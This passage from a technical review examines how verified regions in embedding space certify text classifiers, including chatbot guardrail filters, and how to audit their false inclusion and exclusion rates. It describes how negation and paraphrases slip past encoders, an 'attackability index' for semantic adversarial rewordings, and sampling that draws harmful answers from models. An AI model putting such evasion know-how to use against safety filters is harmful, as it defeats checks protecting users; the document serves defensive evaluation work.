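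The proof is also incomplete. It assumes that two sentences that look the same after words are hidden still look the same once the gaps are filled. This is true if the program chooses the new words from the visible context alone, but Wang and colleagues describe filling a gap with a synonym of the hidden word, and "robot" and "doctor" have different synonyms. They also multiply Δ by a factor γ, which measures how often a visible replacement changes the model's answer. They set γ approximately equal to the winning label's vote share, assuming independence without proving it. Setting γ to 1 would be safe but would give smaller radii. Because of these problems, the published radii are better read as estimates than as guarantees.

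### Rewordings as a declared input

Another option is to list the rewordings and record who vouches for them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) does this for systems that compare a query with stored documents by embedding similarity. The certificate is a file that Lean, a proof checker, can verify. Its inputs include a finite set of sentences that supposedly mean the same as the query.

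Let E(x) be the query's embedding, e′ that of any listed rewording, and R the largest distance between E(x) and a listed rewording. All embeddings have length 1. For any document embedding d,

|E(x)·d − e′·d| = |(E(x) − e′)·d| ≤ |E(x) − e′| ≤ R.

If the similarity between query and document exceeds the threshold by more than R, it also exceeds the threshold for every listed rewording. In an example from Koomullil, a synonym moves the embedding by 0.35 while the margin is 0.10, so the certificate gives no guarantee. For a single document, one could compute the similarity for each rewording, since the list is finite. The bound is useful because it also holds for documents that nobody has stored yet. Multiplying R by the length of the weight vector extends the bound to a linear classifier, but N has a hidden layer and needs a different argument.

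Lean can check the arithmetic but not whether the rewordings keep the original meaning. Koomullil therefore includes in the certificate a named assumption that they do, called the paraphrase oracle. Whoever deploys the system must keep evidence for this assumption, state which inputs it applies to, and test it again every quarter and whenever the program that writes the paraphrases changes. This is the main advance over the word-swapping methods, where the same assumption is implicit in the choice of word list.

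Koomullil tested the scheme on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. A language model wrote 25 rewordings of each question and 15 edits that changed its meaning. The edits are for a separate comparison of distances, which concerns the encoder's quality. Three other language models judged the results and unanimously accepted 95 per cent of them, but this does not show that people would.

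In another test in the pilot, Koomullil computed R from 70 per cent of the paraphrases and checked whether it could predict which of the held-out 30 per cent would change the ten documents that the search returned. F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect predictor, was 0.131 with both encoders, against a target of 0.65 set in advance. The ten documents changed for more than 80 per cent of the paraphrases. With whole paragraphs as queries, F1 was still below 0.15. These results do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing when the margin is smaller than R, but they suggest that its guarantee is seldom useful for ranking search results.

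A developer can also make a certificate look stronger by leaving difficult rewordings out of the declared list, because adding a rewording can only increase R or leave it unchanged. But an auditor can inspect the list, add a rewording, embed it and recompute R in moments, whereas finding a sentence missing from a region requires a search.

### A distribution fitted to harmful prompts

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrail classifiers, which screen messages to and from a chatbot. Harmful messages have no natural seed sentence and nobody can list them all, so the study fits a distribution to known examples. It also borrows the rotated boxes used by Casadio and colleagues. The distribution is defined in the classifier's last hidden layer, so the guarantee is probabilistic but still covers vectors rather than text.

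At that layer the classifier has turned the whole message into one vector x. It computes z = w·x + b, with weights w and a constant b, and squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold τ, which is the same as z exceeding ln(τ / (1 − τ)). Kezins and colleagues model the vectors of harmful messages as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K Gaussian distributions with weights π, means μ and covariances Σ. A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian, so the probability that the classifier flags a message drawn from the mixture has an exact formula:

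P = Σ π [1 − Φ((ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − w·μ − b) / √(wᵀΣw))].

The outer sum runs over the K components, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. No verifier is necessary.

The three classifiers were based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the harmful examples were 10,000 messages from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. Every attempted proof using boxes failed on all three classifiers. For the single box around all the examples, failure was unavoidable because the box contains known harmful messages that the classifiers miss. Running the classifiers on the examples would have revealed these misses, with scores as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama.

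The mixture gives a graded answer. Each classifier has a threshold that best balances the two kinds of error and a lower one that catches every harmful message in a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages. For Llama the two coincide. The counts in the table follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful test messages flagged | Harmless test messages flagged | Probability from the mixture |
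|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |

BERT's 100 per cent is for a threshold of 0.13, at which the classifier also flags more than half of the harmless messages. The figure must be rounded, because a Gaussian always has some probability below any threshold, and at least one of the 10,000 known harmful messages scored below this one, at 0.070.

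The probabilities also don't match the test counts. At a threshold of 0.48, BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful test messages, but the mixture gives 55 per cent, a gap too large to be chance in a sample of 100. Either the test messages are easier to catch than the 10,000, or the single bell curve that Kezins and colleagues used for BERT fits the vectors badly. The share of the 10,000 that score above each threshold would help settle this, but they report only the lowest scores.

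A fitted distribution still has to be checked for what it contains. Suppose identity questions on the invented plane follow a bell curve centred on (2.4, 3.1) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The sum of the coordinates then has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it exceeds 4 with a probability of 98.3 per cent. Kezins and colleagues count a point as inside the distribution unless it falls among the least dense 5 per cent. By that rule, the distribution includes the question about a real person or a chatbot, which the box missed. It also includes "Are you a doctor?", and points near that question count as successes in the 98.3 per cent.

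They checked for such errors by testing whether held-out messages fell inside the regions, much as Casadio and colleagues did. With GPT-2, a single box contained 83 per cent of the harmful messages and, as its precision of 56 per cent implies, about 65 of the 100 harmless ones. Mixtures did better in some set-ups. With BERT, mixtures that included correlations between coordinates contained hardly any harmless messages. With Llama, a mixture without correlations contained up to 97 per cent of the harmful messages, but mixtures of this kind were generally less precise.

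Kezins and colleagues' claim that nobody can turn a point from this layer back into a message is probably too strong, since Morris and colleagues recovered a lot of text from sentence embeddings. However, a layer trained only to separate harmful from harmless messages may keep less of the wording. If decoding works, sampling from the mixture is easier than sampling from a box, because the mixture already specifies how likely each point is.

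Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as invasions of privacy, get no certificate. An operator could refit the mixture to its own users' messages, and the certificate would then apply to a population the operator cares about. But attackers don't draw their messages from that population, and they have a strong incentive to look for messages that the classifier misses.

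With 10,000 known harmful messages, an operator can also count how many the classifier flags, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The mixture adds an estimate for scores so low that few or none of the examples reach them, but this estimate depends on the tails of the fitted curve, where there is the least data to check it.

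## Is the region or the encoder to blame for wrong sentences inside?

When an audit finds a wrong sentence in a verified region, the operator must decide whether to redraw the region or change the encoder. Redrawing the region takes less work, because the encoder stays the same and only the proof has to run again. Changing the encoder moves every embedding, so the operator must also redraw all the regions, retrain N and repeat every proof. Redrawing is enough if a better-shaped region would have kept the sentence out, but it won't help if the encoder puts sentences of opposite meaning in nearly the same place.

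### Comparing distances around one sentence

Koomullil's certificates come with a test of the encoder. For a sentence x, the tester lists edits that keep its meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typing errors, and edits that change it, such as negations, swapped names and altered quantities. Let R be the largest distance from E(x) to an edit that keeps the meaning, and r the smallest distance to one that changes it. The gap is

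Δ² = r² − R².

Koomullil treats a gap of zero or less as a local failure of the encoder. The test needs both distances, because an encoder that mapped every text to the same vector would have a perfect R of 0 but also an r of 0.

If the region is a ball centred on E(x), it can separate the listed paraphrases from the listed wrong sentences only if Δ² > 0. The ball contains every point within some distance t of its centre, so it needs t ≥ R to hold all the listed paraphrases. If Δ² ≤ 0, then r ≤ R ≤ t, so the ball also holds the meaning-changing edit at distance r. If Δ² > 0, the ball with t = R holds all the listed paraphrases and none of the listed wrong sentences.

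The proof also works for a cube centred on E(x) if distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. Koomullil's published gaps use ordinary distance, so they don't settle the question for cubes.

### Boxes and convex hulls

A box around variants need not extend equally in all directions, so the argument can fail for it. Suppose a filter must catch messages that report pain. The seed sentence is "pain when straightening knee", at (2.0, 2.0) on a new invented plane. The negated sentence "no pain when straightening knee" is at (2.1, 2.5), a distance of 0.51 away. The table adds four rewordings one at a time and shows whether each shape, drawn around the seed and the rewordings so far, contains the negated sentence:

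| Rewording added | Embedding | Distance from seed | In the ball? | In the box? | In the convex hull? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My knee hurts when I straighten it | (3.0, 2.2) | 1.02 | yes | no | no |
| Knee pain on extending the leg | (1.4, 1.9) | 0.61 | yes | no | no |
| Straightening my knee is painful | (2.8, 2.7) | 1.06 | yes | yes | no |
| It's agony to straighten my knee | (1.6, 2.7) | 0.81 | yes | yes | yes |

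The gap is already negative in the first row (0.26 − 1.04 = −0.78), and the ball contains the negated sentence in every row. The box excludes that sentence until the third rewording raises the upper limit of the second coordinate from 2.2 to 2.7. A box excludes a sentence if any one coordinate is out of range, and a 30-dimensional box has 30 ranges. But each added rewording can only widen the ranges or leave them unchanged, so covering more right sentences can also let in more wrong ones.

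If the gap is positive, the convex hull contains none of the listed wrong sentences. The ball of radius R is convex and contains all the paraphrases, so it also contains their hull, and every listed wrong sentence lies outside the ball. The box can still contain a wrong sentence, because its corners can be farther from the seed than any paraphrase. In the box around "Are you a robot?", the farthest paraphrase is 0.72 from the seed and the lower right corner is 0.85 away, so a wrong sentence at that corner would be in the box even though the gap was positive.

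| Shape around the seed and its paraphrases | If the gap is positive | If the gap is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ball centred on the seed | holds no listed wrong sentence | holds at least one |
| Convex hull | holds none | may hold some |
| Box | may hold some | may hold some |

The test can attribute an error to the encoder even when redrawing the region fixes it. For example, "Are you a doctor?" is 0.71 from "Are you a robot?", slightly closer than the farthest misspelling, so the gap is negative. The upright box contains "Are you a doctor?", but the rotated box around the same three points does not.

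With enough dimensions, some shape will nearly always separate two short lists of sentences. In 30 dimensions, a flat cut can divide any 31 points in general position into any two groups, for example a seed and six variants on one side and 24 wrong sentences on the other. This can fail only if the encoder puts the points in special positions, for example by giving a right and a wrong sentence the same vector. Separating the listed sentences is therefore little evidence that the region follows the meaning. The encoder is at fault in a practical sense if regions that admit new paraphrases keep admitting new wrong sentences, however the regions are drawn.

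### How often the gap is positive

Koomullil measured the gap on the short questions of the paraphrase pilot, counting all the rewordings and meaning-changing edits of each. It was positive for 29.7 per cent of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and for 19.6 per cent with the open encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. The targets set in advance were 80 and 60 per cent. Koomullil attributes this to the encoders placing short questions mainly by their wording. A negation changes only one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them.

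The type of edit makes a large difference. The table gives the share of questions with a positive gap under text-embedding-3-large when only some kinds of edit count:

| Edits that keep the meaning | Edits that change the meaning | Positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | Another entity | 96.7% |
| Synonyms | Another entity | 91.3% |
| Spacing, capitals, punctuation | Negation | 86.5% |
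| Synonyms | Negation | 83.6% |
| Full paraphrase | Another entity | 84.7% |
| Full paraphrase | One changed attribute, such as a date | 45.0% |

Koomullil ran this breakdown after seeing the main result and presents it as exploratory. Part of the improvement is also automatic, because removing sentences from either list cannot raise R or lower r, and so cannot shrink the gap. By the same reasoning, the 29.7 per cent would probably fall with more paraphrases.

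If the pattern holds for chatbot messages, the robot-identity task is among the easier ones, because its wrong sentences typically replace "robot" with another noun. A filter for serious medical conditions would be harder, because the correct label can depend on a dose or a duration.

With whole paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the gap was positive for all 64 texts under OpenAI's encoder and for 63 under the other. This is surprising, because one negation should matter less in a longer text. The language model that wrote the edits may have changed much more than one word. The median gap was 0.39, and the squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2cos, so even the closest meaning-changing edit typically had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.8 to its original. Adding "not" to a paragraph is unlikely to move its embedding that far. The result for short questions is the relevant one for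 a chatbot filter.

### What happens to negation

Several recent studies find that negation moves an embedding only a little. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that text encoders that generally work well are insensitive to negation and antonyms. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two families of models that embed text and audio together. A negated query was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase, by a factor of 1.07 in one family and 1.05 in the other. In the second family, switching between affirming and denying a sound changed the embedding only 12 per cent as much as naming a different sound.

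A small shift can still be useful if it always points the same way. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" in the text encoder of a model that matches text with images. The difference was 31 per cent of the embedding's length, and the differences for various concepts had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 dimensions of BERT's embeddings that respond strongly to negation, with importance scores of 0.8 or more and a maximum of 0.9987.

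If sentence encoders behave the same way, balls and cosine thresholds are poor tools for excluding negated sentences, but a box may work. It excludes a negated sentence if the correct sentences inside it vary little in the direction of negation and negation shifts the embedding by more than that variation.

*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that a single embedding cannot both match a concept and reject it. The argument concerns systems that rank images by their similarity to a text query, where the similarity score has to do both. The objection is weaker for verified classifiers, because the classifier N is not restricted to similarity and a region can have a boundary across any direction.

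Dimension reduction is a third possible cause, because the 30 directions it keeps may not include one that separates a few negated sentences from the rest. In that case, the encoder's original embeddings distinguish "pain" from "no pain", but the reduction maps them to almost the same point, and redrawing the region in the reduced space can't separate them. An auditor can check for this by comparing the distance between the two sentences before and after the reduction.

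Proposed remedies for negation change the encoder or its output. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* trains the encoder further on contrasting sentences written by a language model, which would require new regions and proofs. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) warns that such training may harm other tasks and instead multiplies each dimension of the finished embedding by a weight, with larger weights for the dimensions that respond to negation.

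Reweighting alone doesn't change which sentences fall inside an axis-aligned box, because multiplying a coordinate by a positive number stretches the box and the embeddings equally. It helps only if it comes before the rotation and reduction, where a heavier weight can keep the negation direction among the 30 dimensions that are kept.

Whether insensitivity to negation is a fault depends on the label. "Are you not a robot?" still asks about identity, so an encoder that places it next to "Are you a robot?" makes the region more useful.

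### Three encoders on the same variants

Casadio and colleagues compared their three encoders by counting how many variants had a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the original sentence:

| Variants | Sentence-BERT 22M | S-GPT 1.3B | S-GPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity questions, typing errors | 87.84% | 98.06% | 98.05% |
| Identity questions, word-level edits | 99.24% | 98.75% | 98.69% |
| Identity questions, reworded by Vicuna | 67.00% | 79.17% | 82.01% |
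| Medical queries, reworded by Vicuna | 92.07% | 90.71% | 92.65% |

The 12,223 rewordings of identity questions are the same in every column, so their meaning can't explain the difference between 67 and 82 per cent. At least 1,834 of them pass the threshold with one encoder and fail it with another. The higher figure doesn't show that S-GPT is the better encoder, since an encoder that placed all sentences close together would score 100 per cent. Comparing the encoders also requires the matching figure for wrong sentences, which r provides in Koomullil's test.

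The boxes drawn with the S-GPT encoders had volumes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than those drawn with Sentence-BERT, so in 30 dimensions each side was on average 54 to 68 times as long. Casadio and colleagues link the larger volumes to the lower share of boxes that Marabou proved. The volumes alone are little help in deciding whether the region or the encoder is to blame, because multiplying every embedding by 60 would enlarge the boxes about as much without moving any sentence in or out. The size of a box matters only relative to the spread of that encoder's embeddings. In the embedding-error test, the larger boxes did not contain more wrong sentences.

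### Paraphrases that are close for one encoder and far for another

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, explain how encoders can disagree so much about one rewording. An attacker uses a reference encoder to check that a paraphrase stays close to the original, and tries to move the target model's embedding as far as possible. Text changes in jumps, so they approximate small rewordings of a sentence by a continuous vector u with q coordinates. For small u, the squared distance moved is uᵀBu under the reference encoder and uᵀAu under the target, where A and B are matrices that describe how each model responds near that sentence. If the paraphrase may move at most η under the reference encoder, the furthest it can move under the target is

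η√λ\*, where λ\* is the largest value of uᵀAu / uᵀBu.

They call λ\* the attackability index. If changing a question from formal to casual wording moves the reference embedding by 0.1 and the target embedding by 0.3, and no other rewording has a higher ratio, then λ\* is 9. A paraphrase allowed to move 0.1 under the reference can then move 0.3 under the target. The wider cubes of Casadio and colleagues have corners 0.27 from their centres, so a move of 0.3 from the centre within the 30 kept dimensions takes the paraphrase out of the cube.

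An auditor can test the region's encoder by using a second encoder as a reference. Rewordings that the second encoder places close to the seed but that fall outside the region are candidates for false exclusions. To look for false inclusions, the auditor searches for edits that barely change the embedding from the region's encoder but greatly change the one from the second encoder.

The reversed ratio can be infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rule this out in their setting by assuming that the reference encoder responds to every direction of rewording, and they remove or adjust any direction for which this fails. A reduced embedding has only 30 coordinates, so if small edits to a sentence can vary in more than 30 independent directions, at least one combination of them leaves the reduced embedding unchanged to a first approximation. Their experiments use between 32 and 128 directions.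 Real edits may not match such a combination exactly, but the calculation shows where a second encoder could detect a change of meaning that the region cannot.

However, a second encoder does not reliably judge meaning. Their reference model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is the small Sentence-BERT model whose boxes Casadio and colleagues found to contain wrong sentences. Koomullil's two encoders also mostly failed together on short questions. Disagreement between encoders is therefore an easy way to choose sentences for people to read, but agreement may only mean that both have the same weakness. The theory is also local, so it is of little use for paraphrases that rewrite the whole sentence.

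### Cosine filtering

Casadio and colleagues filter variants at a cosine similarity of 0.6 to keep doubtful ones from enlarging a box. The filter shrinks the boxes by several orders of magnitude. The trained network's precision on the robot-identity test set hardly changed with Sentence-BERT and rose by about three percentage points with S-GPT 2.7B.

The filter relies on the same encoder that is being tested. On vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.6 corresponds to a distance of 0.89, so a negation that shifts the embedding by 0.31 still has a similarity of about 0.95 and passes easily. The filter can also discard good paraphrases that the encoder misplaces. With Sentence-BERT, it removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of identity questions, whereas people had judged only a fifth to a quarter mislabelled in a sample of 50. Even if the filter caught every wrong rewording, roughly a tenth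 of all the rewordings would be correct ones that it discarded. This estimate is rough because the sample was small.

Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity does not directly measure meaning. The number of boxes with a wrong sentence did not fall after filtering. Filtering with a different encoder would make the check less circular, but the two encoders could still share weaknesses.

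### Clustering and shrinking

Casadio and colleagues use k-means to cluster the positive sentences by the distances between their embeddings, then draw a box around each cluster. With 250 clusters, the average box volume for robot identity fell to 6.42 × 10⁻²², from 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ for the single shrunken box. Clustering can remove wrong sentences that lay in the empty space between clusters, in which case the original region was at fault, but it cannot remove a wrong sentence that the encoder places in the middle of a cluster. Because clustering doesn't guarantee boxes free of wrong sentences, Casadio and colleagues combine it with shrinking.

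Their shrinking algorithm handles the known wrong sentences inside the box one at a time. For each one, it finds the nearer side of the box in every dimension and counts how many right sentences would fall outside if that side moved just past the wrong sentence. It then moves the side that excludes the fewest right sentences.

A box shrunk to exclude a list of wrong sentences always excludes all of them, whatever the encoder. Each step of the algorithm puts one wrong sentence outside the box, and later steps only make the box smaller, so no excluded sentence can come back in. A perfect score on that list therefore gives no information about the encoder or about any other wrong sentence.

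The box around "Are you a robot?" runs from 2.4 to 3.4 in its second coordinate and contains "Are you a doctor?" at (2.5, 2.5). Moving the lower side to just above 2.5 excludes that sentence, along with one misspelled variant of the seed. If "Are you a docter?" embeds at (2.5, 2.6), it is still inside the smaller box, and only a test with sentences the algorithm never saw will find it.

The step size should also be checked, because it may be too small to exclude even the known wrong sentences. Casadio and colleagues give the distance by which the side moves past the wrong sentence as e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds so small a change to nothing unless the coordinate itself is almost zero. If the software uses this value literally, the side could stop exactly at the wrong sentence, which would then remain in the region because a box includes its sides.

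To find out whether the region or the encoder is at fault, an auditor can hold out some wrong sentences and some paraphrases, then shrink the region using the rest. If the smaller region excludes most of the held-out wrong sentences and keeps the held-out paraphrases, the original region was too wide and shrinking it has fixed the problem. If the wrong sentences stay inside, or the paraphrases drop out with them, the auditor should check whether the two groups separate better in the encoder's full space, before dimension reduction. Better separation there suggests that the dimension reduction is at fault. If separation is just as poor, that is a good reason to change the encoder.

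## How the rates of false inclusion and false exclusion are estimated

An operator who has redrawn a region or changed the encoder needs a number that shows whether the change helped. Researchers use different measures. Casadio and colleagues count the regions that contain a wrong sentence, Kezins and colleagues compute a probability from a fitted curve, and Appapogu and colleagues grade the text decoded from sampled points. Operators mainly want to know how often a message inside the region has the wrong meaning, and how often a message with the right meaning falls outside. Both probabilities depend on which texts people send.

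### The two rates

Let D be a named probability distribution over texts, for example the messages that users sent to one chatbot in one month, or the output of a program that rewrites sentences. A written labelling rule decides which texts have the right meaning. Let S be all the verified regions of one class taken together. For a text s drawn from D,

false inclusion rate = P(s has the wrong meaning, given that E(s) lies in S),

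false exclusion rate = P(E(s) lies outside S, given that s has the right meaning).

As a classifier that flags every text inside it, S has a precision of one minus the false inclusion rate and a recall of one minus the false exclusion rate. N's precision and recall are different quantities, because N also flags texts outside the regions. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives the example of a short list of specific keywords, which finds few irrelevant documents but misses many relevant ones. A set of small regions probably behaves the same way.

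The false inclusion rate also depends on how common the right meaning is. Suppose a share π of the texts in D have the right meaning, a share a of those land in S, and a share b of the other texts land in S. Then

false inclusion rate = (1 − π)b / (πa + (1 − π)b),

while the false exclusion rate is 1 − a, whatever π is. For identity questions, the network that Casadio and colleagues trained on filtered variants gives a = 21.65 per cent and b = 0.25 per cent. The table applies the formula to these two figures:

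| Share of messages that ask about identity | False inclusion rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The regions, the encoder and the proofs are the same in all four rows, so the differences between the rows show that a false inclusion rate means little without a stated D. A chatbot's users probably ask about its identity in far fewer than half of their messages. The lower rows are not forecasts, though, because many of the wrong sentences in the dataset resemble identity questions, and ordinary messages would land in the regions less often.

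### What generalisability and embedding error estimate

Generalisability, the share of V that lands in S, estimates a, which is one minus the false exclusion rate. The estimate is unbiased if V is a random sample of the right-meaning texts in D. It applies only to the D that produced V, which for Casadio and colleagues is their set of generated variants. Variants that have lost their meaning distort the estimate. If 210 of 300 variants land outside S, including all 30 invalid ones, the apparent false exclusion rate is 70 per cent, but the rate among valid variants is 180 in 270, or 67 per cent.

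Embedding error estimates neither rate, because it counts a faulty region once, however many right and wrong sentences the region contains. It also grows with the size of the test. If each wrong-class sentence lands in a given region with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n sentences lands there is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For q = 0.00001 this gives:

| Wrong-class sentences tested | Regions with at least one |
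|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 40,270 | 33% |
| 54,400 | 42% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The regions are the same in every row. The two middle figures come from the same experiment, in which Casadio and colleagues planned sixteen variants for each of 3,400 wrong-class sentences (54,400 in total) but reported results for 40,270. With this invented value of q, that difference alone would change the embedding error by nine percentage points.

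The same growth appears in a test of chatbots. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models and counted those that drew at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B the share rose from 1.6 per cent with one answer per request to 74.0 per cent with 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B at first but worse after 1,000 answers per request. Two embedding errors are therefore comparable only if the test sets have the same size and come from the same source.

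Real wrong sentences do not land independently, and the published ones crowd into one to three boxes. That slows the growth when an auditor adds more variants of the same sentences. It also means that embedding error can rank regions differently from the rates. Casadio and colleagues' counts are enough to compute both rates for their own pool of variants, in which right and wrong sentences are about equally common:

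| Encoder and network | Embedding error | False inclusion rate | False exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, baseline | 0.03% | 2.1% | 97.1% |
| Sentence-BERT, trained, all variants | 0.03% | 0.9% | 81.0% |
| Sentence-BERT, trained, filtered variants | 0.09% | 1.0% | 78.3% |
| S-GPT 1.3B, trained | 0.06% | 0.5% | 87.2% |
| S-GPT 2.7B, trained | 0.03% | 0.3% | 86.5% |

The network trained on filtered variants has three times the embedding error of the baseline, yet a sentence inside its regions is half as likely to be wrong. There are too few faulty regions for any of these differences to be reliable. Embedding error is still useful for estimating how many regions an operator needs to inspect or delete, but it doesn't measure how often sentences inside the regions are wrong.

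### A worked audit

In this example, which uses invented counts, an operator has 750 verified regions for identity questions. To estimate false exclusion, five people each reword 60 of the seed sentences, and 210 of the resulting 300 held-out paraphrases land outside the regions. To estimate false inclusion, the operator embeds all 2,000,000 messages that the chatbot received in a month. The regions contain 1,500 of these messages, and reviewers read a random sample of 300 from those 1,500.

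The estimate of the false exclusion rate is 210 in 300, or 70 per cent. An exact binomial interval shows how far chance could have moved it. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing exactly k such paraphrases among n is

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The lower limit of the 95 per cent interval is the p at which a count of 210 or more has a probability of 2.5 per cent, and the upper limit is the p at which a count of 210 or fewer has that probability. The interval runs from about 64 to 75 per cent.

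This treats the 300 paraphrases as independent, which they aren't. If one rewording of a question falls outside the regions, the others probably tend to as well, so the sample contains less information than its size suggests. A common adjustment divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of paraphrases per seed and ρ is the correlation between two paraphrases of the same seed. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the divisor is 3, so 300 paraphrases count as 100. The interval for 70 in 100 is about 60 to 79 per cent. If ρ were 1, the audit would in effect have tested 60 sentences.

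An auditor can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for pairs of review comments on 82 scientific papers, grouped by paper. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recomputes the rate from all their pairs, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. Here the auditor would draw 60 seeds with replacement each time, and include all the paraphrases of each seed drawn.

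Grouping variants by source query also matters for the published results. None of 12,709 variants of non-medical queries fell inside a verified medical region. If the variants were independent, that would put b below 0.024 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But Casadio and colleagues made five variants of each sentence by adding typing errors, so their 5,260 variants of this kind would have come from only 1,052 source queries. If all the variants of a query land inside or outside together, the bound is 0.28 per cent, twelve times as high. With a at the published 70.6 per cent and one medical query in every 100 messages, that bound on b still allows a false inclusion rate of 28 per cent.

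### No errors in 300

Suppose the reviewers find no wrong message among the 300 they read from inside the regions. The usual approximate interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from zero to zero, which is absurd. The exact method asks how high the rate could be without making such a clean result implausible. The chance of drawing 300 right messages in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and setting it equal to 5 per cent gives

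p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The false inclusion rate is therefore at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. When reviewers find no wrong messages, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts. With 30 texts, the rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 texts. If the reviewers had found three wrong messages, the exact two-sided interval would run from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

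This sample needs no correction for grouping, even if half of the messages read "are you a robot", because the reviewers drew messages at random from all those inside the regions, and repeated wordings are part of that population. A correction would be needed if a few users had sent most of the messages and the operator wanted a rate that also holds for other users.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

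The reviewers may be wrong about meaning. Casadio and colleagues' two annotators agreed poorly on whether variants kept their label (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect). An auditor who uses a language model to read more texts adds that model's mistakes. Either way, two error rates describe the judge. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong sentences that it marks as wrong, and its specificity is the share of right sentences that it passes. If p is the share of sentences marked wrong,

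corrected rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends it with an interval for when the two error rates are themselves estimates.

Suppose the judge marks 15 of the 300 messages as wrong, or 5 per cent. On a calibration set of sentences whose meaning a panel has settled, the judge passes 96 of 100 right sentences and marks 90 of 100 wrong ones as wrong. The corrected rate of wrong messages is (0.05 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.86, or 1.2 per cent. Because the judge wrongly marks 4 per cent of right sentences, it would mark about 12 of the 300 messages even if hardly any were wrong, so most of the 15 are probably false alarms.

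The correction widens the interval. Without it, 15 in 300 gives about 3 to 8 per cent. Lee and colleagues' formula gives 0 to 6.3 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the variance comes from having only 100 right sentences in the calibration set. With 1,000 of them and the same error rate, the upper limit falls to 5.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot of about ten sentences per class, then drawing the rest of the calibration set from the class that adds more uncertainty. For a region with few wrong sentences, this is usually the class of right sentences.

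Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which estimates the share of Pinterest views that go to content that breaks the rules. If the true share is 0.1 per cent and the judge wrongly marks 0.1 per cent of acceptable items, about half of the items it marks are false alarms. They advise correcting the estimate once the judge's false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

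Missed errors make the estimated rate too low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check of customer-service agents caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, so its near-zero defect counts are weak evidence about the true rate. If a judge catches one wrong sentence in five and marks none of the 300 as wrong, the upper bound on the true rate is about 5 per cent instead of 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, so a judge that often misses errors and often flags correct sentences is of little use. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60 per cent, the denominator is 0.2, and the formula multiplies any error in p by five.

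The formula also assumes that the judge errs as often on the audited sentences as on the calibration set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that a larger calibration sample narrows the interval but does not remove this assumption. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under some differences between the two sets, but only if the judge's error rates carry over. They may not carry over to sentences inside a region, which resemble the seed in wording and often lie close to the line between the classes. The calibration sentences should therefore come from inside the regions too. Right sentences are easy to find there, but wrong ones are scarce by design, so the auditor has to take them from just outside, which makes the estimate of sensitivity less certain.

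### Why false inclusion is harder to estimate

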